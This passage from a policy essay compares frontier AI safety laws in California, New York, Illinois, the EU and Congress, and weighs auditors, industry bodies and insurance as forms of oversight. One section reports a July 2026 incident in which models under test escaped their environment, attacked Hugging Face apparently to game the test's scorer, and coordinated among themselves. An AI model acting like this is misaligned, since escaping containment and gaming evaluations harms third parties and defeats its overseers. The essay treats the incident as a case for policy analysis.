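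Foreign authorities became less trusting as well. Canadian officials promised closer involvement in reviewing aircraft certified by the FAA. This was a change of direction, because three weeks after the Lion Air crash, Canada and the FAA had adopted a plan to work towards accepting each other's approvals with little or no technical review. David Turnbull, Canada's director of aircraft certification, later told the committee that Canada would lose the ability to adjust its scrutiny if it accepted approvals on those terms.

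### How to share a review without copying its mistakes

The risk of mutual recognition is that a medical device can be sold across Europe with approval from only the most lenient notified body, while countries that accept the home regulator's judgement of an aircraft also miss whatever that regulator missed.

Regulators can avoid much of the duplication by sharing test results while reaching their own conclusions. They also need to choose for themselves what to re-examine, including some systems that nobody has flagged, as the colleges in Gujarat did when they re-checked a random share of pollution readings. The Canadian committee recommended that Transport Canada withhold approval until it had resolved every significant concern, which would prevent it from setting aside technical disputes to meet delivery dates.

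Regulators can reduce the work of such checks by dividing it among themselves. If ten foreign regulators each repeated a different tenth of a certification that took 160,000 hours and shared their findings, they would recheck every part in a total of 160,000 hours, instead of the 1.6 million they would need if each repeated the whole certification.

Regulators who divided the work this way would still miss dangers that arise from how the parts interact. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing never evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the documents it submitted. At least one of the foreign regulators would therefore also have to review the aircraft as a whole.

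## Which way AI safety laws have moved since 2025

Since 2024 the European Union and three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, a first test of whether governments undercut, outdo or copy one another in regulating it. California has the most to lose by being strict, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia are all headquartered there.

California has the most to lose by being strict, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia all have their headquarters there.

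### Four sets of rules

California's first attempt, SB 1047, was much stricter than the laws that followed. It would have put duties on computing providers and auditors as well as developers, and it included a "kill switch" for shutting a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to Xinhua, he objected that it based strict standards on a model's size without properly considering whether the model was used in high-risk settings. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law that mainly requires developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks.

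New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. Illinois's legislature had passed its own law, SB 315, by early June 2026.

The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, before any of these. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. This comparison draws on CSIS and on the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*:

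| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered (operations used in training) | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵, or chosen by the EU's AI Office |
| Company revenue that triggers full duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | No revenue test |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours or 15 days | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
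| Outside audit or evaluation | Optional | Optional | Required | Required by the code, with exceptions |

The Illinois deadline is uncertain because the Future of Privacy Forum gives it as 72 hours and CSIS as 15 days. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone.

The EU's rules cover many more models than the state laws do. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. On those estimates, the state laws covered at most three models and the EU's rules about eighteen, though both numbers have probably risen since. The EU's rules also cover more kinds of harm. The states define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, while the EU's code also covers large-scale manipulation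 and threats to fundamental rights.

### What later laws copied and what drafts lost

New York's RAISE Act ended up with much of the text of California's law. An early version covered models that cost at least $100 million to train and some much cheaper models trained to imitate larger ones. Legislators replaced both tests with California's. A pending Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, also adopts California's test.

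After California's law, the enacted state laws became stricter on most points. New York set a shorter reporting deadline than California, set a maximum fine of $3 million for repeat violations (California's limit is $1 million per violation), and required large developers to keep ownership information on file with the state. But it left out California's protection for employees who report dangers. Illinois matched New York's fines and filings, included protection for those employees, and added mandatory audits.

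Individual bills, by contrast, lost requirements as they went through the legislatures. California added compulsory outside evaluations to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed them before the final vote. It also dropped a plan for the attorney general to propose covering smaller developers. The first version of the RAISE Act also required outside evaluations, but legislators removed them because of fierce opposition. In Virginia, a plan to license independent verification organisations (IVOs) was reduced to an order to study the idea. Michigan's H.B. 4668 still includes compulsory audits, but it is far from passing, and it would let developers decide whether and how to report incidents.

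This pattern fits Swire's account of lobbying better than it fits a prisoner's dilemma between states. Companies could weaken each bill without any state offering them looser rules, and the next state then started from the law the previous one had passed.

CSIS argues that the rules evolved together because the same companies, researchers and campaigners worked on all of them, and it doubts that the similarities come from a Brussels effect. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then led a working group on the EU's code. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from an executive order President Biden issued in 2023.

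Copying also spreads mistakes. If someone built a dangerous model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, none of the three state laws would cover it. The EU's law would, and the AI Office can also extend it to smaller models that it considers dangerous. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, yet the law he later signed also relies on size.

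### How companies responded

Companies have mostly tried to change these laws instead of relocating to avoid them. Anthropic still had its headquarters in San Francisco in November 2026, more than a year after Newsom signed SB 53. Moving would probably not help a developer much, since it would still want customers in California and New York. OpenAI supported California's 2026 audit laws, perhaps because it hopes that a single federal law will replace state rules.

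Companies have withheld products, but mainly for reasons other than AI safety laws. In July 2024 Meta said it would keep a new version of its Llama model out of the EU because regulation there was unpredictable, though its main dispute was over using Europeans' data for training. Anthropic limited access to Mythos in April 2026 because of security risks, and the June order that cut off foreign users was an export control.

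Some evidence suggests that developers apply one standard everywhere. According to CSIS, Oxford researchers compared several companies' published safety frameworks with the EU's code in 2025 and found a great deal of agreement. However, the companies had helped shape the code, so the two may agree only because the code followed existing practice. Meta also refused to sign the code in July 2025, although the AI Act still applies to its models.

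Publishing a framework is also easier than carrying it out. CSIS cites a 2025 safety index in which only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for abilities that could help with biological or cyber terrorism. By February 2026 a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its latest model, which OpenAI denied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). If a law's strongest requirement is that a company publish and follow its own plan, the company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

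### An escape that the laws may not have covered

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to steal the answers to the test. The attack involved more than 17,000 separate actions, according to a letter from the Iowa Attorney General (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the models also worked together through message boards without human involvement. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it days before OpenAI connected the attack to its tests, according to KQED.

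Not all the state laws had taken effect by then, but their definitions show which incidents they would have covered. The Future of Privacy Forum says a reportable incident under these laws generally involves actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. A break-in at another company doesn't clearly meet that test. The laws also cover a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, so OpenAI's duty to report could depend on whether the models deceived it or just exploited a flaw it had overlooked.

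The EU's code fits the incident more easily. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody is hurt. But some of the models were unreleased, so it is less certain that the EU's rules applied to them during testing.

A shorter deadline speeds up reporting only after the developer has noticed the problem. Suppose a model escapes and its developer finds out a week later. The developer must report by day 10 under a 72-hour rule, day 12 under a five-day rule and day 22 under a 15-day rule. If it had noticed at once, it would have had to report by day 5 under the five-day rule, which is sooner than day 10 under the 72-hour rule. Requirements to monitor models during testing may therefore do more good than shorter deadlines.

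States responded with powers they already had. On August 3, Iowa's attorney general announced that a coalition of 15 states was demanding answers from OpenAI, though only three states had passed frontier safety laws (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026)). In November California sued the company, calling it a public nuisance and accusing it of making deceptive claims about safety (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also accuses it of stonewalling state investigations (CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026)). Overlapping enforcers can thus make up for a gap in one law, but a lawsuit four months later is much less useful than a prompt report.

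### California's bills of December 2026

California legislators opened their new session on December 7 with bills much stricter than SB 53. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, a bill by state senator Josh Becker. It would require developers to report monthly on how they use their computing power. If AI were advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems, the state's emergency services office could limit frontier research, restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, or delay a company's internal use of a new model.

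Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, wants a temporary ban on developing AI that can improve itself without human help. The Assure Act would put outside auditors in major AI companies and extend California's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026)). The bill package also calls for emergency plans to shut down unsafe AI (KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026)).

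California is therefore considering outside checks and shutdown measures again, after rejecting them in 2024 and 2025. The July incident probably helped revive them, since Bonta supports Becker's bill as a way to deal with problems behind his lawsuit. But the new bills are first drafts, and both SB 53 and SB 813 lost their strongest provisions before Newsom signed them.

### Congress and the states

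Congress at first tried to block state AI laws while putting little in their place. In 2025 a budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws. Its supporters cut this to five years, but that July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

The Trump administration then tried other kinds of pressure. Its executive order of December 2025 raised the possibility of challenging state AI laws in court and withholding some federal money from states with "onerous" ones. The threat did not stop New York, where Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act the same month, but it may have discouraged other states from starting on laws of their own.

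On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the draft Great American AI Act, which would bar states for three years from enforcing laws specifically about developing AI models. In return, the federal government would adopt much of what those laws contained and add licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs). Each large developer would have to hire an IVO within a year of the law's passage, and every six months after that, to check its compliance and judge whether its precautions were adequate. The IVO would see unredacted documents, and federal officials could order extra audits after an incident.

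This draft would have given Californians and New Yorkers compulsory audits but stopped their states from adding anything stronger for three years. Becker's limits on research would almost certainly have been invalid. The effect on other laws is less clear. States could still have regulated how companies offer chatbots to the public, but a rule requiring a company to train its chatbot differently might have counted as regulating development. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

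Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the draft's main safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act on July 23. The bill would set national standards for incident reports, risk assessments and independent audits, and a developer's duties would depend on its size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Fathom, the group behind SB 813, welcomed the bill as a step towards "a competitive market of independent verifiers" (Capitol Releases). If developers choose and pay their verifiers, as in the June draft, the licensing body will have to prevent the leniency that hired auditors showed in Gujarat.

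Eleven AI bills passed committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The White House preferred agreements with companies to regulation. It announced an executive order and an industry accord on September 29 (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In October, a federal task force told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

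In December, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) notes that the agreement is not binding, so companies that had defeated compulsory audits in two states were promising only voluntary ones.

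By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Schiff | Trahan |
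| Who evaluates models | Government staff inside companies | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers |
| Main control | Binding federal safety standards | Approval before any release | Power to block, but no binding federal standards |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The SAFE AI Act would also let federal officials limit how quickly a company's models gain new abilities, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and it has only one Republican sponsor. None of the three bills is law, and Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act.

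All three would give AI a system like the one for American air pollution, in which the stricter of the federal and state rules applies. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts could also introduce competition between verifiers, so the strictness of a federal evaluation might still depend on which verifier a developer used.

### What a two-year record can show

There is little sign so far of a race to the bottom. New York and Illinois copied California's law and added to it, rather than passing weaker laws to attract its developers. But a state that wants to be lenient can pass no law, and most states have passed none on frontier safety. New York and Illinois also have fewer frontier developers to lose than California, so they risk less by being strict.

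The laws of 2025 look most like a race to the middle, since New York gave up its own tests for California's. In 2026 the trend was towards stricter rules, with Illinois's audits and much stronger bills in California and Congress. This doesn't prove that governments were trying to outdo one another, because the release of Mythos and the July escape alarmed legislators everywhere at the same time. Each government might have reacted the same way even if no other had been regulating AI.

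Three state laws allow only two comparisons between one law and the next. If each new law were equally likely to be stricter or weaker than the one before, there would be a one-in-four chance that both later laws were stricter. The laws are also not independent, because many of the same people worked on them. Enforcement can differ widely under identical rules, as it did among American bank examiners, so the texts of the laws are little evidence of how they will be enforced.

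Becker's bill will be a harder test than the laws passed so far because it could slow companies' research, while SB 53 mostly requires them to publish documents. Developers would have a much stronger reason to leave California, so the state would have more to lose by passing it.

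## How far this evidence applies to frontier AI

Researchers could compare New York's vehicle testers because thousands of garages had carried out millions of tests. In frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five leading developers, and researchers have no catastrophe to learn from. The evidence from other industries still helps, but some of it applies to AI much better than the rest.

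### Which arrangement each difference favours

The small number of developers favours a single regulator. Its staff could get to know every company, and the Institute for Security and Technology thinks government could test five companies' models faster and more independently than a private industry starting from scratch. Competing private regulators would struggle to find enough clients.

The shortage of people who can test frontier models counts against overlapping regulators as well as competing ones. Building an evaluation that reliably measures what assessors want to know remains notoriously difficult, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). Suppose a country has 60 people who can test a model for biological dangers, and a thorough test needs 20 of them. One regulator employing all 60 could run three tests at once,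 while six regulators with ten testers each could not run any unless they pooled their staff.

Frontier AI changes fast, which favours regulators that can rewrite their tests quickly over those that need a new law to do so. But the Institute for Security and Technology warns that an agency free to update its own standards is always open to influence from the companies that know most about the technology. Public consultation limits that influence but takes time. Fast change also means governments learn less from each other's experiments, because a test that worked on last year's models may miss what newer ones can do.

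Harm that crosses borders is a reason against having competing regulators. It is a reason for having a single regulator only if that regulator has authority everywhere the harm occurs, and no AI regulator has such wide authority.

Overlapping regulators are most valuable when a mistaken approval can't be undone, because a second regulator has a chance to refuse. Regulators could ground the 737 MAX, but nobody can recall an AI model that thousands of people have downloaded. Online release also weakens the case for letting each country decide separately. Americans escaped thalidomide partly because its harm showed up abroad first, but a model posted online reaches every country on the same day, so regulators can't rely on earlier evidence from abroad.

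The lack of past failures hurts competing regulators most, because neither governments nor customers can tell from results which ones are careful. It is also a problem for a single regulator, whose staff could rely on a useless test for years without finding out. Regulators using different methods might at least notice that they disagreed.

### One lenient country among ten

Suppose ten countries each have a developer that could build a model capable of causing a global disaster, and each country's regulator has a 2 percent chance a year of letting that happen. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten avoid a disaster in a given year is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent. That leaves about an 18 percent chance of disaster each year, and 64 percent over five years. If one regulator covered all ten countries and had the same 2 percent failure rate, the risk would be 2 percent a year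 and about 10 percent over five years.

The single regulator loses this advantage if harm stays in the country that allows it, as it might with a model that gives bad medical advice. Its mistakes would then affect all ten countries at once, while ten independent regulators would almost never all fail in the same year.

| Chance in one year | Ten separate regulators | One regulator for all |
|---|---|---|
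| Harm spreads: a given country suffers it | 18% | 2% |
| Harm stays put: a given country suffers it | 2% | 2% |
| Harm stays put: all ten countries suffer it | Almost zero | 2% |

A single regulator's mistaken refusal also binds everyone. Suppose each regulator has a 2 percent chance of wrongly blocking a model that would help scientists design a vaccine. Ten separate regulators would almost never all block it, and a vaccine developed in one country could help the rest.

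Which of the two cases applies depends on several assumptions, most importantly whether the harm spreads. An engineered disease would spread, and so would a dangerous model that anyone could download. The number of countries with a capable developer also matters. If only two have one, rather than ten, the chance of a disaster is about 4 percent a year instead of 18. The single regulator does better than the ten as long as its own failure rate is below 18 percent. Correlated errors make overlapping regulators less useful, but here they lower the total risk. If all ten regulators relied on the same tests and always failed together, that risk would be only 2 percent.

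No world regulator exists, so in practice a government can reduce only its own country's share of the risk. In the example, eliminating one country's 2 percent would lower the total only from 18.3 to 16.6 percent. But the risk may not be spread evenly. If American developers had a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster each year and the other nine countries' developers had 1 percent each, the total would again be about 18 percent. Cutting the American figure to 2 percent would lower it to about 10 percent. A strict national regulator would therefore reduce the total risk much more in a country with most of the leading developers.

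### Whether AI companies can move or choose

A lenient country is a bigger problem if developers can move there. The 2025 article *AI regulation* describes their options as a game. When a government regulates an activity on its territory, a company can comply, leave the market, or move the activity abroad and keep serving the same customers. If the company moves the activity, the government can tolerate the move or extend its law to the activity abroad.

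Google Books is the article's example of a successful move. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence in copyright law, and then offered the service to Europeans. Such moves are easy with digital products because customs can't stop them at the border. The article still finds them fairly rare, partly because companies expect governments to respond with laws that apply abroad.

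The EU's AI Act can apply to developers anywhere if their systems affect the EU market, so moving an office to escape it would achieve little. Moving a training run might achieve more, because the Act requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and lawyers don't know whether that law covers training outside the EU. Developers can also withhold products, and Apple and Meta have both kept new models out of Europe.

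How these moves add up depends on how much governments disagree and how much companies gain from selling one product everywhere. The article describes four possible global outcomes:

| Outcome | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Governments tolerate some evasion, and companies can adapt products cheaply | Consumer protection |
| International harmonisation | Differences become so costly that governments agree on common rules | Competition law |
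| One government's rules spread | Companies follow a large, strict market's rules everywhere | Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers |
| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Google and Meta leaving China |

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold predict that AI regulation will be fragmented, with occasional cooperation among allies, because governments see leadership in AI as a matter of national security. In a shorter account of the same work, they worry instead that companies could persuade governments everywhere to adopt the same light rules.

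The prediction is plausible for relations between the United States and China. It fits frontier safety laws in California, New York and the EU less well because those laws have become more similar, although these governments are not strategic rivals. The article does not estimate how often companies would move, so it is better as a list of possibilities than as a forecast.

Moving helps a company avoid limits on training or internal research, such as those in Becker's bill, more than it helps the company avoid rules on sales. The company could do the research elsewhere and still sell the result in California. But rules that apply only to sales don't cover models that a company never sells, including some of those that attacked Hugging Face.

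If AI developers hired their own evaluators, they could switch evaluators without moving their operations, so the evidence from Gujarat's auditors and New York's garages would be a better guide than the evidence on factories.

### Evaluators who depend on the companies they check

Outsiders can rarely examine a frontier model without the developer's help. *Frontier AI auditing* finds that most assessments rely on public information or limited access that the developer controls by contract.

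The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how many kinds of help outside investigators may need. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another safety group. METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy. But the researchers had some 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to review, so they used AI agents for much of the reading, and OpenAI provided about $400,000 in free credits to run the agents.

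*California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the researchers investigating the attack used a model from the same family as one that took part in it. Related models may miss the same things, and METR says its AI helpers were often unreliable. The researchers warned that relying on OpenAI's credits could weaken the investigation (Perrigo, 2026, *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*).

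OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, excluded its own response to the incident, and could redact anything not already public. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admits that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected its decisions about drafting and redaction. An evaluator that charges nothing can therefore face some of the same pressure as a hired inspector, because it still needs companies to invite it back.

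METR's work was still valuable. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the researchers back twice, and on the last visit gave them more data to fill gaps they had pointed out. OpenAI deserves credit for that, but a company with more to hide could have refused.

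Few independent groups could afford such an investigation. Many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate, according to Tech Policy Press. Fortune (2026) reports that AVERI, an institute that campaigns for independent audits, had raised $7.5 million by January 2026 towards the $13 million it needed for 14 staff and two years' work. The full amount would give it about $460,000 per person per year to cover all its costs. Sixteen investigations that each used $400,000 of computing would use up a year's budget.

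Assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a common fund, as in Gujarat, would remove the pressure that fees create. But AI evaluators would still need access to the developer's model and records, whereas Gujarat's engineers could sample a chimney with their own instruments. A law would have to give evaluators the right to see the model and records, and to report to the regulator without the developer's consent. An evaluator with its own computing budget could also use a rival's model to analyse a company's transcripts.

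### Five ways to combine the arrangements

Most current proposals mix a central authority with some role for states or private bodies. They differ most in who chooses the tester and who can stop a release.

| Design | Who chooses the tester | Who can stop a release | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing authority with assigned evaluators | Government | Government | Few qualified evaluators to assign |
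| National minimum that states may exceed | Depends on each law | Federal or state government, if the law allows | Too few experts for repeated tests |
| Testing by government staff | Government, from its own staff | Government | Recruiting and paying experts |
| Industry body under public supervision | The industry body | The body or its supervisor | Influence of its members |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The insurer, by refusing cover | Losses too large to insure |

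When a licensing authority assigns evaluators at random, the share of dangerous models that get through depends on the average evaluator, not on the most lenient or the strictest. Suppose three evaluators miss 30, 10 and 10 percent of dangerous models. A developer that knew these rates could choose the first evaluator, and 30 percent of its dangerous models would get through. Random assignment would cut that to about 17 percent. If every model had to pass all three evaluators and their mistakes were independent, only 0.3 percent would get through, but evaluators are scarce and would have three times as much work.

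The licensing part of this design may be less radical than it sounds, since Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licences as effectively a formal version of the Trump administration's current approach. Fewer of the proposals include assignment. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* criticizes OpenAI's plan because it would let developers hire their own auditors without requiring those auditors to have a government licence or follow rules on financial independence. Fathom supports licensed verifiers but leaves open whether there should be one verifier or a competitive market. Connecticut's new pilot scheme lets the state approve up to five.

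A national minimum that states may exceed offers the best protection against a weak federal regulator. In September 2026, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation and Consumer Reports asked the Senate for such a minimum, along with binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). But if every state ordered its own tests, the same few experts would have to repeat their work. States could avoid this by using the federal test results and deciding for themselves whether a model was safe enough.

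Testing by government staff avoids having to find independent private evaluators. But the Institute for Security and Technology notes that government lacks access to models, the latest testing methods and the skilled staff that developers have. Government agencies also lack a workable system for sharing secret information with the people who would test models.

Testing would cost little for an industry of this size. Suppose five developers each release four major models a year, and each model takes ten people six weeks to test. That is 1,200 person-weeks a year, or about 26 full-time testers. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026) uses $1 million a year as a benchmark for the pay of excellent AI engineers. At that rate, the testers would cost $26 million a year, and $400,000 of computing for each model would bring the total to $34 million. The obstacle is that Congress limits the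 pay of ordinary civil servants to far less than $1 million.

### An industry body under public supervision

An industry body could pay such salaries, which is one reason Thomas wants an AI version of FINRA, the private regulator of American brokers. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a similar body, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that work on an executive order to create one later stalled.

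Thomas would include every developer with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations. The body's own staff would write the rules and test models, including those that companies use only internally. A levy on providers of computing power would fund the body, giving individual developers less financial influence over it. If the body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, its government supervisor could write one.

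The supervisor's power to step in is a sensible safeguard against an industry that would rather do nothing. The plan for the board is less convincing. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, much as FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. But each new independent governor would need majority support from both groups. If the industry had five governors, three of them could block any candidate they expected to be too strict. FINRA also oversees thousands of firms, while the AI body would regulate about five, so each firm would have much more power within it.

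The Cato Institute predicts that such a body would not stay independent of government for long. American stock exchanges began regulating themselves under federal supervision in 1934. An early chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission compared its powers to a loaded shotgun behind the door, but Congress greatly expanded those powers in 1975 after self-regulation proved inadequate. Courts also require government to keep the final say over private bodies that can force companies to obey. Closer supervision makes the body more accountable but reduces the speed that was the reason for creating it.

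Cato would instead create several specialised bodies, such as one for cyberattacks under the federal cybersecurity agency and one for biological dangers under the health department. CAISI, the federal centre that evaluates AI models, would set minimum standards for them all. This would waste less talent than most kinds of overlap, because biologists and computer security experts do different work. Cato acknowledges the danger that developers would try to get their models classified under the most lenient body. Congress could prevent that by having every body review every frontier model, in which case the strictest body's decision would prevail.

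### Compulsory insurance

The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes liability insurance as an alternative to verifiers that developers choose and pay. A developer could still shop around for an insurer, but an insurer that underestimated the danger would lose its own capital in a disaster, whereas a lax verifier would mainly lose future business.

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) makes the fullest case for relying on insurers, which set safety conditions, inspect their customers and charge more for riskier conduct. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, accepts that insurance can make customers careless. But he thinks AI companies already take too little care, because they are racing one another and could never pay for the worst disasters.

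His best example is nuclear power. In the 1970s insurers expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, which proved roughly right. A government report at the time estimated one in every 20,000 years. For a country with 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate meant an incident every four years, and the government's meant one every 200. Insurers had very little data but a strong reason to be realistic. AI changes faster than reactors do, but testers can attack a live model far more cheaply than they could stress-test a power station.

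Insurers have a financial incentive to prevent losses only up to the amount they cover. OpenAI's cover reportedly stops at about $300 million, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Trout puts the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at roughly $16 trillion. Suppose a developer has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a disaster that large, and a precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would avert an average of $8 billion of harm a year, but it would save an insurer with $300 million at stake only $150,000 a year, so the insurer would have little reason to insist on it. A developer worth $1 trillion would have far more at stake than its insurer.

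Competition could also reward an insurer that ignored rare disasters and charged less, since it might go many years without paying for one. Regulators would need to check that insurers held enough capital and accounted for such disasters.

Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risks altogether. CSIS reports that American state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI from corporate policies. Generative AI fails three standard tests of insurability because the largest possible loss is too big, nobody knows how often losses will occur, and insurers can't see how their customers use AI. One faulty model could also harm thousands of customers at once, so insurers can't rely on good results in one part of their business to cover losses in another. Exclusions apply to careful and careless companies alike, so they don't reward companies for being careful.

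These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, but developers also have trouble finding enough cover. If the law required developers to carry insurance anyway, large companies might set up subsidiaries to insure themselves, and no outsider would have money at risk. Trout would prefer a mutual, an insurer that the developers own together. Each developer would have a reason to watch the others, because all would help pay for any one company's disaster. If that failed, government could require insurers to cover AI through a shared pool.

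AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests requiring developers to issue catastrophe bonds as a condition of their licence, which could draw more capital from investors. Investors would put money into a fund and receive regular payments from the developer, but would lose the money if a specified disaster occurred. The contract would have to define that disaster precisely, which is difficult for a kind of accident that has never happened.

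Insurance also depends on liability. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't make companies account for the harm they cause unless victims can sue them. Even then, an insurer may find it cheaper to pay lawyers than to improve safety. Trout describes insurers whose lawyers stopped investigators from telling a company what they had learned about a cyberattack on it, because the findings could have been evidence of negligence.

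CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal scheme, like the one for nuclear accidents, for losses too large for private insurers. Insurers would then have a reason to prevent losses only up to the point where the government began to pay. Taxpayers would bear the risk beyond that point, and the government would need its own way to decide which models were safe enough to release.
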